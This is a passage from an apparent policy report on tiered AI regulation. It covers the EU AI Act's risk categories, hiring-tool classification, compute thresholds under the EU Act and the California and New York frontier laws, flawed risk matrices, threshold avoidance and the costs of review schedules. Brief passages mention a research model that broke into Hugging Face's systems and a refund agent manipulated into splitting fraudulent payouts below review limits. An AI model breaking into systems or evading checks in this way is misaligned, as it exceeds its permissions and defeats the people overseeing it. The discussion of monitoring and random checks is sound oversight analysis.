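The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

| Tier | Example | Main consequence | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that infers employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use it | Since February 2025, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Mandatory requirements, including human oversight | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
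| Transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot | The provider must make clear that it is an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Voluntary codes of conduct | No deadline |

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists only three tiers: unacceptable, high and minimal. The transparency duties are hard to rank as a tier because they can also apply to high-risk systems.

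The biggest difference in paperwork is between high-risk systems and the tiers below them. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on high-risk systems and one on systems with transparency duties. Prohibited systems also have only one article, because a ban takes less explanation than the conditions for permitting a system.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, as with some medical devices. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas such as employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Whether Annex III covers a system depends on its "intended purpose", as described by its provider (the company that develops or sells it) in instructions, advertising and technical documents.

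None of the four tasks in the running example is on the list. Unless its code runs something like a power grid, the agent falls into the lightest tier, perhaps with a duty to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. A tool that ranks applicants for a receptionist's job will have to meet all the high-risk requirements, but the AI Act adds no oversight of an agent that buys reactive chemicals, though other laws cover dangerous chemicals.

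The agent could still become high-risk because an employer could screen job applicants with it, a use unrelated to chemicals. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool sold as suitable for almost any task counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider clearly rules them out in all its materials. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

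### Classifying a hiring tool

Suppose a provider sells software that reads CVs and gives recruiters a list of the five best candidates. Annex III covers this tool because it lists recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The tool stays covered even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that the law requires oversight of high-risk systems, so having oversight doesn't remove a system from the tier. This avoids the circularity in *Recursive Governance*, where adding a human check could lower the risk score that had justified the check.

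The provider might next try the exemption in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
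- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The ranking tool meets none of the four conditions for exemption. Under the draft guidelines, sorting applications by type can be a procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is a judgement of their value. The draft guidelines also require no assessment of harm beyond these conditions. A listed system that meets one of them can therefore be exempt even if some risk remains, and a system that meets none is high-risk however little harm it could do.

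Even a tool that met a condition for the exemption would lose it if it profiled people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Most software that judges applicants does this, so in hiring the exemption mainly helps tools that handle applications without judging anyone. A program that audits anonymous records of past hiring for bias can also be exempt, but not if it looks for inconsistencies by evaluating individual recruiters.

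Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise a provider who misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

The examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page and in the draft show how small a change can move a tool across the line.

| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
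| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | It evaluates people |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It has no part in the selection |
| Writes a job description from skills a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | The recruiter has settled the content |
| Chooses the required skills itself | High-risk | It affects who can get the job |
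| Ranks vacancies for a job seeker | Not on the list | The job seeker controls it |

The line between writing up a list of skills and choosing the skills is easy to defend, because the choice determines who has a chance of being hired. The last row is harder to justify by stakes alone. Software that matches people to jobs could use the same algorithm whether an employer or a job seeker runs it, and could steer women towards worse-paid work in both cases. But a job seeker can ignore the advice, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them.

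A provider can't exempt the ranking tool by dividing it into modules that each look procedural. The draft treats linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, and applies the same rule to AI agents.

### A step followed by a slope

Under the Act, a system either needs human oversight or doesn't, but the amount it needs varies. Article 14 calls for measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. A tool that ranks 50 applicants a year for one shop and one that ranks two million for a chain of employment agencies are both high-risk, but the second should get much more oversight.

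The oversight required by Article 14 is zero below the high-risk line, jumps at the line, and then rises with the stakes. The cost model produced the same pattern when review had a set-up cost. In the model, that cost was work any reviewer would have to do, but under the Act much of it is documentation that the Act itself requires. The cost therefore justifies the jump only if the documentation prevents enough harm to be worth having.

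Article 14 doesn't specify how much oversight should increase with risk once a system is above the high-risk line. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that providers and the organisations that use their systems still have to assess and quantify the risks themselves. The tiers mean that lawmakers don't have to measure each system's risk, but only providers below the high-risk line avoid most of that work.

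Article 14 is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on security cameras against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people make the same mistakes, which is likely when they look at the same blurred picture.

National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can get someone arrested or refused entry, so the exception allows less oversight where a mistake may do the most harm. The best argument for the exception is that an officer looking for a suspect at a station may not have time to find a second qualified person.

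One of the newest bans depends on safeguards as well as use. It takes effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. Adequate filters therefore make such a generator legal, and the rule isn't circular because removing them would make it illegal again.

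### How often the tier is unclear

Several groups have tried to classify real systems and could not place many of them. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study of AI systems in companies, put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk one. It was unclear whether the other 40% were high-risk, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

That study used drafts of the law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which also contains classifications from 2023, leaves out the Article 6(3) exemption and consists mostly of industrial systems. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many systems are high-risk under the final Act.

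The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* surveyed 628 startups and could not classify 69, or 11%. Of the remaining 559, about 25% were high-risk, 26% had transparency duties and 48% were low-risk. None had a prohibited use. Depending on how the 69 should be classified, between 23% and 34% of all the startups were high-risk. This range is much narrower than in the company study, but the samples are too different to show that the law has become clearer.

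Classification also takes both legal and technical expertise, and a small company may employ no one with either. For the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), computer scientists and a legal scholar worked together to classify systems under an early draft of the law. Each side recognised some high-risk cases that the other missed.

Doubt of this kind is expensive because a provider's duties differ so much between categories. A provider who wrongly assumes that a tool is exempt risks a penalty, and one who wrongly assumes that it is high-risk pays for a lot of unnecessary documentation. This is Kolber's objection to bumpy rules. Under a smooth schedule, the same doubt would change the provider's duties only slightly. One advantage of categories, however, is that a clear answer about one interview scheduler settles the matter for most others.

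The European Commission has been slow to provide those answers. The Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The draft's chapter on Annex III runs to more than 140 pages. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

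### Moving the date instead of the line

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI before most of them had taken effect. The duties for uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

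Frontier companies loosened their commitments for a similar reason, since the safeguards they had promised did not yet exist. EU lawmakers kept the threshold where it was and gave everyone more time to comply, which weakens the rule less than moving the threshold would. The Act's original bans and transparency duties already apply, but the tier with the most requirements does not yet.

The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission's proposal would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, but it would also have given opponents of the rules a reason to delay the standards.

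Lawmakers also rejected a proposal to stop registering systems that providers have judged exempt. Registration is a small burden compared with full compliance, and it gives authorities a list of the judgements they may want to check.

The new dates create a threshold based on when a system reaches the market. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 must comply only if its provider substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Suppose two providers release identical ranking tools, one in November 2027 and the other a month later. The second provider must meet every high-risk requirement, while the first may avoid them for years. The first also has a reason to put off major updates, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

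The amendments also narrowed one category. An AI feature in a car or medical device no longer counts as a safety component if it serves only convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that recommends music to a driver therefore needs no special assessment, but software that could disable the brakes does, even if its maker calls it a convenience feature.

### Counting operations

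A general-purpose model has no single use, so the EU has separate tiers for these models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes training compute above 10²³ operations as an indication that a model which can generate text, images or video is general-purpose. Article 51 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure.

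Developers can work out roughly where a planned model will fall before they build it. In training a standard language model, each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) takes part in about six operations for every token of text. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵. Using 17 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it can notify a regulator before the model exists. A capability threshold gives less warning because the model has to exist before anyone can test it.

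The threshold is also easy to apply. A company with 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour would need 29 days and about $14 million to reach 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission puts the cost of such a model somewhat higher, in the tens of millions of euros. A company that has spent $50,000 on computing can therefore be sure, without hiring a lawyer or running tests, that it has not trained a model that reaches the threshold.

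The compute threshold alone doesn't settle a model's status. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore works much like the initial filter that Koessler and colleagues recommended.

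### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A training run of that size would take more than nine months on the chips in the last example and cost about $139 million.

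New York originally had a different test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a version that applied to models with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. A dollar threshold is a worse trigger than a count of operations because the cost of the same training run falls as chips improve and varies with the discount a company negotiates.

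Both states now add a second threshold, based on revenue, for heavier duties. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The states' compute and revenue thresholds thus determine which developers must have capability or risk thresholds, and the developers choose what those thresholds are.

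Revenue shows, at best, which developers can afford the paperwork. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and still not count as large. A developer whose revenue jumped from $400 million to $2 billion in one year would not count as large until the next. The cost model gives a reason to worry more about companies with little to lose, since bankruptcy limits how much of the harm they pay for and they buy too little review, but the revenue threshold gives these companies lighter duties.

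Penalties affect how much the step matters in practice. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. It might publish a document to avoid such a penalty, but it probably wouldn't postpone a profitable model.

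### Why operations are a poor guide to danger

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years and a month. Soon after that, a developer could match the models California now covers while staying below the EU's lower threshold.

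Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem. As more companies can afford to train models with 10²⁵ operations, the line covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. In 2025 the Commission said a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Shortly before the 2026 amendments became law, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions put the number of models above the EU line at more than 30, apparently based on a count by the research group Epoch AI. The figure is rough and could be too low, since many developers don't disclose their training compute.

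Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes this necessary. But the two trends require opposite changes, since raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models that happen to be large, while lowering it would cover efficient models that are dangerous. A single threshold can't do both, though the Commission could compensate by relying more on its power to designate models individually.

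Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also breaks the link between compute and capability. By the formula, training a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens generated by a frontier model takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly one eightieth of the EU's upper threshold. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a frontier model with 500 billion parameters would need another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is still well below the threshold. The small model might learn a particular dangerous skill, even though it won't match the large one at everything.

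EU rules partly address this. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a smaller, more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model does. The variant is therefore in at least the lower tier, but not necessarily the upper one.

Finally, a user can get more out of a finished model by using more compute to run it, which doesn't add to its training compute. Even if a model rarely writes a working attack on some piece of software, an attacker who tries hundreds of times may get one, and can usually tell which attempt worked by running it. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through long tasks).

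These weaknesses matter less if regulators use the compute threshold only to decide which developers to question first. A developer planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations has the money to answer questions and is more likely than most to produce something new. The threshold is much less suitable for deciding which models need no attention.

### What each trigger misses

Sorting by use works badly for general models whose most dangerous abilities aren't tied to any use the law lists. The research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had no customers and didn't fall under any use in Annex III. A training-compute threshold would probably have covered it, given its size.

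Sorting models by training compute fails for small models that make important decisions about people. Training a CV-ranking model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 17 million times fewer than the EU's upper threshold. But if thousands of employers use the model, it could shut the same people out of work everywhere they apply.

| | Use listed in Annex III | Use not listed |
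|---|---|---|
| Model above the compute line | A frontier model that ranks applicants: both triggers apply | A frontier model that finds software flaws: only compute applies |
| Model below the compute line | A small CV-ranking model: only use applies | A small model that orders laboratory chemicals: neither applies |

The EU uses both triggers, so its main gap is the bottom right of the table, where the use isn't listed and the model is below the compute threshold. California and New York's frontier laws use only the compute trigger and leave the whole bottom row to other laws. Using both triggers doesn't help the company in the running example decide how much attention to give each of the agent's tasks, because none of the tasks is a listed use and they all run on the same model.

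The Commission can narrow the gap by designating smaller models or by adding uses to Annex III, which it must review every year. But someone must notice the danger first, and the fewest reporting duties apply to systems in the bottom right. An exempt hiring tool at least appears in a public register, while an agent that runs on a small model and buys chemicals may not appear in any.

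## How tiering schemes fail

The gap in EU law comes from the triggers lawmakers chose, but tiers can fail in some ways whatever the trigger. Broad categories can rank a large risk below a smaller one, and developers can keep a system just under a threshold. Small risks can add up without any of them reaching a threshold, and a system can become more dangerous after it is classified. A smooth schedule avoids only some of these problems.

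### Larger risks in lower tiers

Many organisations sort risks with a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

The simplest grid scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk high if both scores are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. The company with the agent might get these results, using invented figures.

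| Problem | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website outage | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| Leak of customer data | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Medium |
| Wrong supplies ordered | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Clumsy emails | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The leak has nearly twice the expected loss of the outage but ranks below it because its probability falls just short of the cutoff. Giving severe harms extra weight makes the error larger. With the exponent from Farmer's line, the leak counts 2.6 times as much as the outage.

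The wrong supplies have four times the expected loss of the clumsy emails but get the lower rating. In both rows, the probability equals 0.75 minus the severity. Among risks that fit this formula, every one rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every one rated low, so tossing a coin would rank them better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks like these, which become less likely as they become more severe. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this pattern in many if not most uses of a matrix, because risk management has already made the most serious accidents rarer.

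Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that tainted blood can spread, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were rarer, but every infection rated medium was still a larger risk than every one rated low. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only when the researchers generated extra data points that fitted the same pattern. The loss of detail was a bigger problem in practice. The low rating covered a thousandfold range of risk, which can mean a difference of nearly 14 hours in the review model. Cox estimates that a typical matrix may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

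Careless design adds further errors. JPT, an oil-industry magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers examined contained risk matrices with inconsistent colours, where some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

The best repair is to calculate the expected loss, or a tail-weighted version of it, before dividing the results into tiers. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a scheme like this for drinking water in Alberta, which scores probability and severity numerically and bases the rating on their product. Someone has to supply the numbers, and the ranking can't be better than they are. A company that prefers to keep its matrix can at least label it well. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,699 people in which labels on a geometric scale made matrices easier to understand when the underlying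 scales were not linear, though a matrix was not always better than plain text.

The error in the table can't occur under a smooth schedule based on expected loss, because such a schedule doesn't sort probability and severity separately. It can still misrank systems if its trigger is a poor proxy for risk. The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy.

### Staying just under the line

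When duties begin all at once at a threshold, firms can save money by staying below it. Suppose each extra employee adds €10,000 a year to a firm's profits, and any firm with 50 or more employees must spend €60,000 a year on legal duties. A firm with 49 employees that hired three more would gain €30,000 a year but spend €60,000, so it stays at 49. Growing is profitable only for firms that expect to pass 55 employees. So we would expect many firms with 49 employees and hardly any with 50 to 54.

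Once a French firm has 50 employees, it has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its employment contracts in detail. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used French tax records and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, and fewer large firms than the usual distribution of firm sizes would predict. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

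But many of the firms with 49 employees on paper actually had more. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted employees from payroll records, which are hard to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their size on tax returns jumped from about 50% to 70% as their true size reached 50. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, and firms with 51 tended to leave out two. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no penalty, and it seems to have helped firms avoid setting up a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* size passed 49.

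The economic cost of the threshold is still in dispute. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found signs that it has little effect on firms' growth, so the true cost may be smaller than the earlier estimate. Garicano and colleagues had noticed that the drop at 50 was weaker in payroll data, but this changed their estimates little because those depended mainly on the shortage of larger firms. The evidence of false reporting is harder to dispute. For oversight, false reporting is worse than firms really staying at 49 employees, because a firm that hides ten employees to stay below the threshold avoids the duties meant for firms of its actual size.

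Evidence about AI developers is much thinner, and it concerns three different ways of staying below a line.

- **Splitting.** *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers might one day train a dangerous model across several computing clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. This is a forecast about technology that is still improving.
- **Shrinking.** *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could keep a large model in-house and sell only a smaller one that had learned from it. The paper identifies a loophole and does not report that anyone has used it.
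- **Relabelling.** In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its customary safety report. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI had also said that the model beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming.

The label on GPT-4.1 may have been accurate, since a model can be good at programming without being the most capable overall. But OpenAI chose the label itself, and relabelling a model is much easier than making it smaller. The law firm Slaughter and May still finds unclear definitions in the AI Act, and such definitions make it easier to argue that a system belongs in a lower tier.

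AI seems to have no equivalent of the French spike so far. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's upper compute threshold within months, so the duties it triggers evidently don't deter everyone. A spike below the threshold would also be hard to detect, because many developers don't disclose their training compute.

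In the review model, a jump makes it much more tempting to understate the stakes. Suppose a team pays for its own reviews, each with a $1,000 set-up cost. If it describes a $1,700 task as a $1,600 one, it falls below the $1,618 threshold and saves $1,428. If there were no set-up cost and review rose smoothly, the same lie would save only $12. A smooth schedule still leaves a small reward for understating the stakes at every level. Halving any estimate saves $139, provided the task still gets some review.

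### Independent measurements and buffers

The French case suggests measuring the trigger from records that serve another purpose. Employers reported their payrolls accurately because social security depended on them and errors could bring heavy fines. For AI, a regulator could compare a developer's declared training compute with the cloud provider's bills, and a company could look up an agent's permissions in the access system instead of asking the team that built the agent. This approach reduces privacy somewhat and requires reconciling records that define things differently. In France, the headcount on tax returns differed from the one in labour law, which few outsiders could calculate.

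A buffer puts the working threshold below the level that matters, so that a small measurement error doesn't leave a dangerous system in a low tier. Caputo and colleagues would size each buffer to the likely measurement error. They would also make buffers larger in higher tiers and demand stronger evidence before anyone shrinks one.

Suppose the company's estimates can be wrong by 20% in either direction. To catch every task with a true expected loss above $1,618, it has to review every task estimated at about $1,294 or more. Without that buffer, the worst mistake is skipping a task with a true expected loss of $2,022, which costs the company about $360 more than reviewing it. With the buffer, the worst mistake is reviewing a task with a true expected loss of only $1,078, which wastes about $460. For ordinary tasks, the buffer costs more than it is worth. It makes sense where missing a dangerous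 system would be far worse than checking a safe one, which supports the larger buffers in higher tiers.

Buffers also don't stop deliberate avoidance, because anyone who knows about the buffer can stay below it instead. They can also be intrusive. *The Closing Window* notes that if developers learned to split training among small clusters, governments could lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster, but would then have to track many more computers.

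### Small risks that add up

In the cost model, a task with an expected loss below $200 gets no review, even if there is no set-up cost. Suppose a million small systems each have an expected loss of $100. None of them would be reviewed individually, but their combined expected loss is $100 million.

This is not always a mistake. Half an hour of review on each system would cost $50 million in total and prevent only about $22 million of losses. If the systems fail for unrelated reasons and no cheaper safeguard exists, it is better to accept the losses and perhaps insure against them.

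The answer changes if all the systems run on the same model. Suppose each of a million systems has a 1% chance of losing $10,000. If they fail independently, about 10,000 will fail, and the total loss will be $100 million, give or take $1 million. If one fault in the shared model makes them all fail together, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion.

The expected loss is $100 million in both cases, but a single review of the shared model can now protect every system. By the formula, the company should spend 26.2 hours on that review, at a cost of about $2,600. Even if the reviewer can't detect the errors behind 5% of the expected loss, the review prevents almost $95 million of it. The original scheme failed because it assessed each system separately, when the risk came from the model they shared.

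Risk matrices are especially bad at detecting when small risks add up. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists this among the method's limitations, since no number of low risks in a matrix adds up to a medium one. Courts face a similar difficulty in judging conduct. Fennell observes that a momentary lapse may fall on one side of a legal line when a court considers it alone and on the other when the court treats it as part of a pattern. The problem is worse at larger scales, because no single company can see the total. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of AI risk management tend to focus on each company's own process, although society bears the combined risk.

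People can also deliberately split a large risk into small ones. Suppose the company checks every refund above $200 and none below. A fraudster who persuades the agent to pay out $5,000 in 26 refunds of about $192 avoids every check. Under the smooth schedule, the company checks a share of refunds equal to the amount divided by $500, so it would expect to check ten of the 26. It would also expect to check ten if the fraudster asked for 500 refunds of $10. Under strict proportion, splitting a payment never reduces the expected number of checks, though a reviewer who sees one $10 refund has to look at the customer's other refunds to notice the fraud.

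A logarithmic schedule lacks this protection. It assigns 12.4 hours of review to a $100,000 task, but none if a team divides that task into a thousand $100 tasks. The schedule that allocates review hours most efficiently across separate tasks is therefore easy to evade by splitting tasks.

One way to fix this is to cap the total, so that the agent can issue no more than $2,000 of unchecked refunds a day, however small each one is. If 100 customers are each due $50, the cap stops the agent after 40 refunds, and the other 60 customers have to wait for a person. If each review takes two minutes, this adds two hours to a reviewer's day. The company also has to keep one running total for all its agents, or the fraudster will move on to the next agent when the first reaches its limit. The cap is itself a threshold, so people can still adjust their requests to stay under it.

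Capping the number of systems that depend on one model would reduce the harm from a shared fault, but it would also mean paying for several models and testing each one. The cap helps less if the models were trained on similar data, because they may share the fault anyway.

### Systems that change after classification

A tier reflects what someone knew about a system on the day they assigned it. Suppose the refund agent starts with an expected loss of $150 a month, well below the $1,618 at which review begins. The company then offers it to ten times as many customers, and later gives it a tool that doubles the harm from each mistake. Either change alone would keep the expected loss below the threshold, at $1,500 with the extra customers or $300 with the tool, but together they raise it to $3,000. The agent now warrants more than five hours of review a month, although its underlying model hasn't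 changed.

The model can change too. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a model far above or far below a compute threshold will stay on the same side of it, whatever the fine-tuning has taught it. Letting a model work for longer can also raise the stakes. OpenAI found that long-running models' persistence helps them solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

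Sometimes the danger grows without any change to the system. Caputo and colleagues say this can happen when a skilled new group of attackers appears or someone discovers a way around a model's safeguards. A threshold can also become outdated, as the EU's compute threshold does when algorithms or hardware improve.

A smooth schedule is just as vulnerable to outdated information, but the damage may be smaller, because a task whose stakes have grown unnoticed still gets the review it had before, while under a threshold it may get none. A smooth schedule is also easier to keep up to date. A small increase in the estimated stakes adds a few minutes of review, while moving a system to a new tier may require a formal decision that its owners will resist.

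The usual fix is a list of events that require the system to be reclassified. For the company's agents, the list could include a new tool, access to new data, fine-tuning, a large increase in use and any serious incident. EU law allows for some of this, since a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the European Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

Such a list can create a lot of work. If the company has fifty agents and each changes twice a month, it will need 1,200 reassessments a year. At two hours each, they would take 2,400 hours, which is more than one person's full-time job. Teams may also put off useful updates, including safety fixes, to avoid the paperwork. The company could reduce the work by having software recalculate the expected loss after every change and calling in a person only when the result approaches a threshold. Caputo and colleagues suggest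 grouping similar older models and testing a representative from each group when a new technique might make them all more capable. They caution that nobody yet knows whether similar models respond similarly to new techniques.

A list of events that trigger reassessment can miss gradual growth. An agent whose user base grows by 10% a month has more than three times as many users after a year, though no single month's increase looks large. The company should measure each change from the last full assessment, not from the previous month. It also needs an expiry date for every classification, because changes in the outside world don't appear in its records.

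### Random checks in the lowest tier

False reports and outdated classifications leave dangerous systems in a tier where nobody is looking for them. One remedy is to pick some low-tier systems at random and assess them as if they were new. Monitoring even a sample of supposedly low-risk runs would have given OpenAI some chance of noticing the research model it had left unmonitored.

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 systems in its lowest tier, and 100 of them belong in a higher one. If it examines 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. At two hours per system and $100 an hour, this costs $60,000. Finding none would be reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% of the systems are in the wrong tier, provided that the examiners recognise misclassified systems when they see them. They may not, because people often miss things they rarely encounter, so the regulator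 should mix in a few systems it already knows are misclassified.

Random checks also discourage false reports, but only if the penalty is large enough. The team that understated its $1,700 task saved $1,428. With a 3% chance of an examination, the penalty must exceed $47,600 for lying to lose the team money on average. French employers who gave the wrong headcount on their tax returns faced no penalty, so more frequent checks alone would have changed little.

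Sampling is much less effective at finding a single catastrophic system. If only one of the 10,000 is dangerous, examining 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 95%, the regulator would have to examine 9,500 systems at a cost of $1.9 million, and oversight of the lowest tier would hardly be light anymore.

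## Combining a floor, a slope and a stop line

Random checks correct some wrong classifications, but only after the company has acted on them. The company therefore needs a schedule that limits the damage when its estimates are wrong, and the cost model can measure that damage in dollars. For example, a task might have a true expected loss of $100,000, with a reviewer who again costs $100 an hour and removes about 39% of the remaining loss each hour.

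### The price of a wrong estimate

Suppose the company can either follow the cost model's smooth schedule or use two tiers, with 4 hours of review for tasks it estimates at less than $50,000 and 12 hours for the rest. Each cost below is the reviewer's fee plus the expected loss that remains after review.

| Company's estimate | Smooth schedule | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.4 hours, $1,443 | 12 hours, $1,448 |
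| 10 times too low | 7.8 hours, $2,782 | 4 hours, $13,934 |
| 100 times too low | 3.2 hours, $20,322 | 4 hours, $13,934 |
| 1,000 times too low | No review, $100,000 | 4 hours, $13,934 |

The two schedules perform almost equally well when the estimate is correct. A tenfold underestimate does much less harm under the smooth schedule, because the task loses only 4.6 hours of review instead of eight. But once the estimate is more than about 68 times too low, the tiers do better, because even the lower one guarantees four hours of review. A smooth schedule with a four-hour minimum would give the same protection.

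Someone also has to produce the estimate, and deciding which side of $50,000 a task falls on is easier than estimating its expected loss. Suppose the finer estimate costs $1,900 more, and that a fraction *e* of estimates are ten times too low under either schedule. The average costs are then

Smooth: $1,900 + $1,443 + $1,339 × e

Tiers: $1,448 + $12,486 × e

These are equal when *e* is about 17%, so the tiers are cheaper if errors are rarer than that.

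The result depends heavily on the $1,900 cost of an estimate, which is more than the review itself costs. If a hundred similar tasks can share one estimate, the cost falls to $19 per task, and the tiers are cheaper only if fewer than about one estimate in 800 is wrong. This favours a smooth schedule for similar tasks such as refunds, and tiers for unusual decisions. The result depends much less on whether both schedules have errors equally often. With an estimate at the full $1,900, the tiers would still be cheaper at error rates below about 15%, even if the finer estimate were never wrong.

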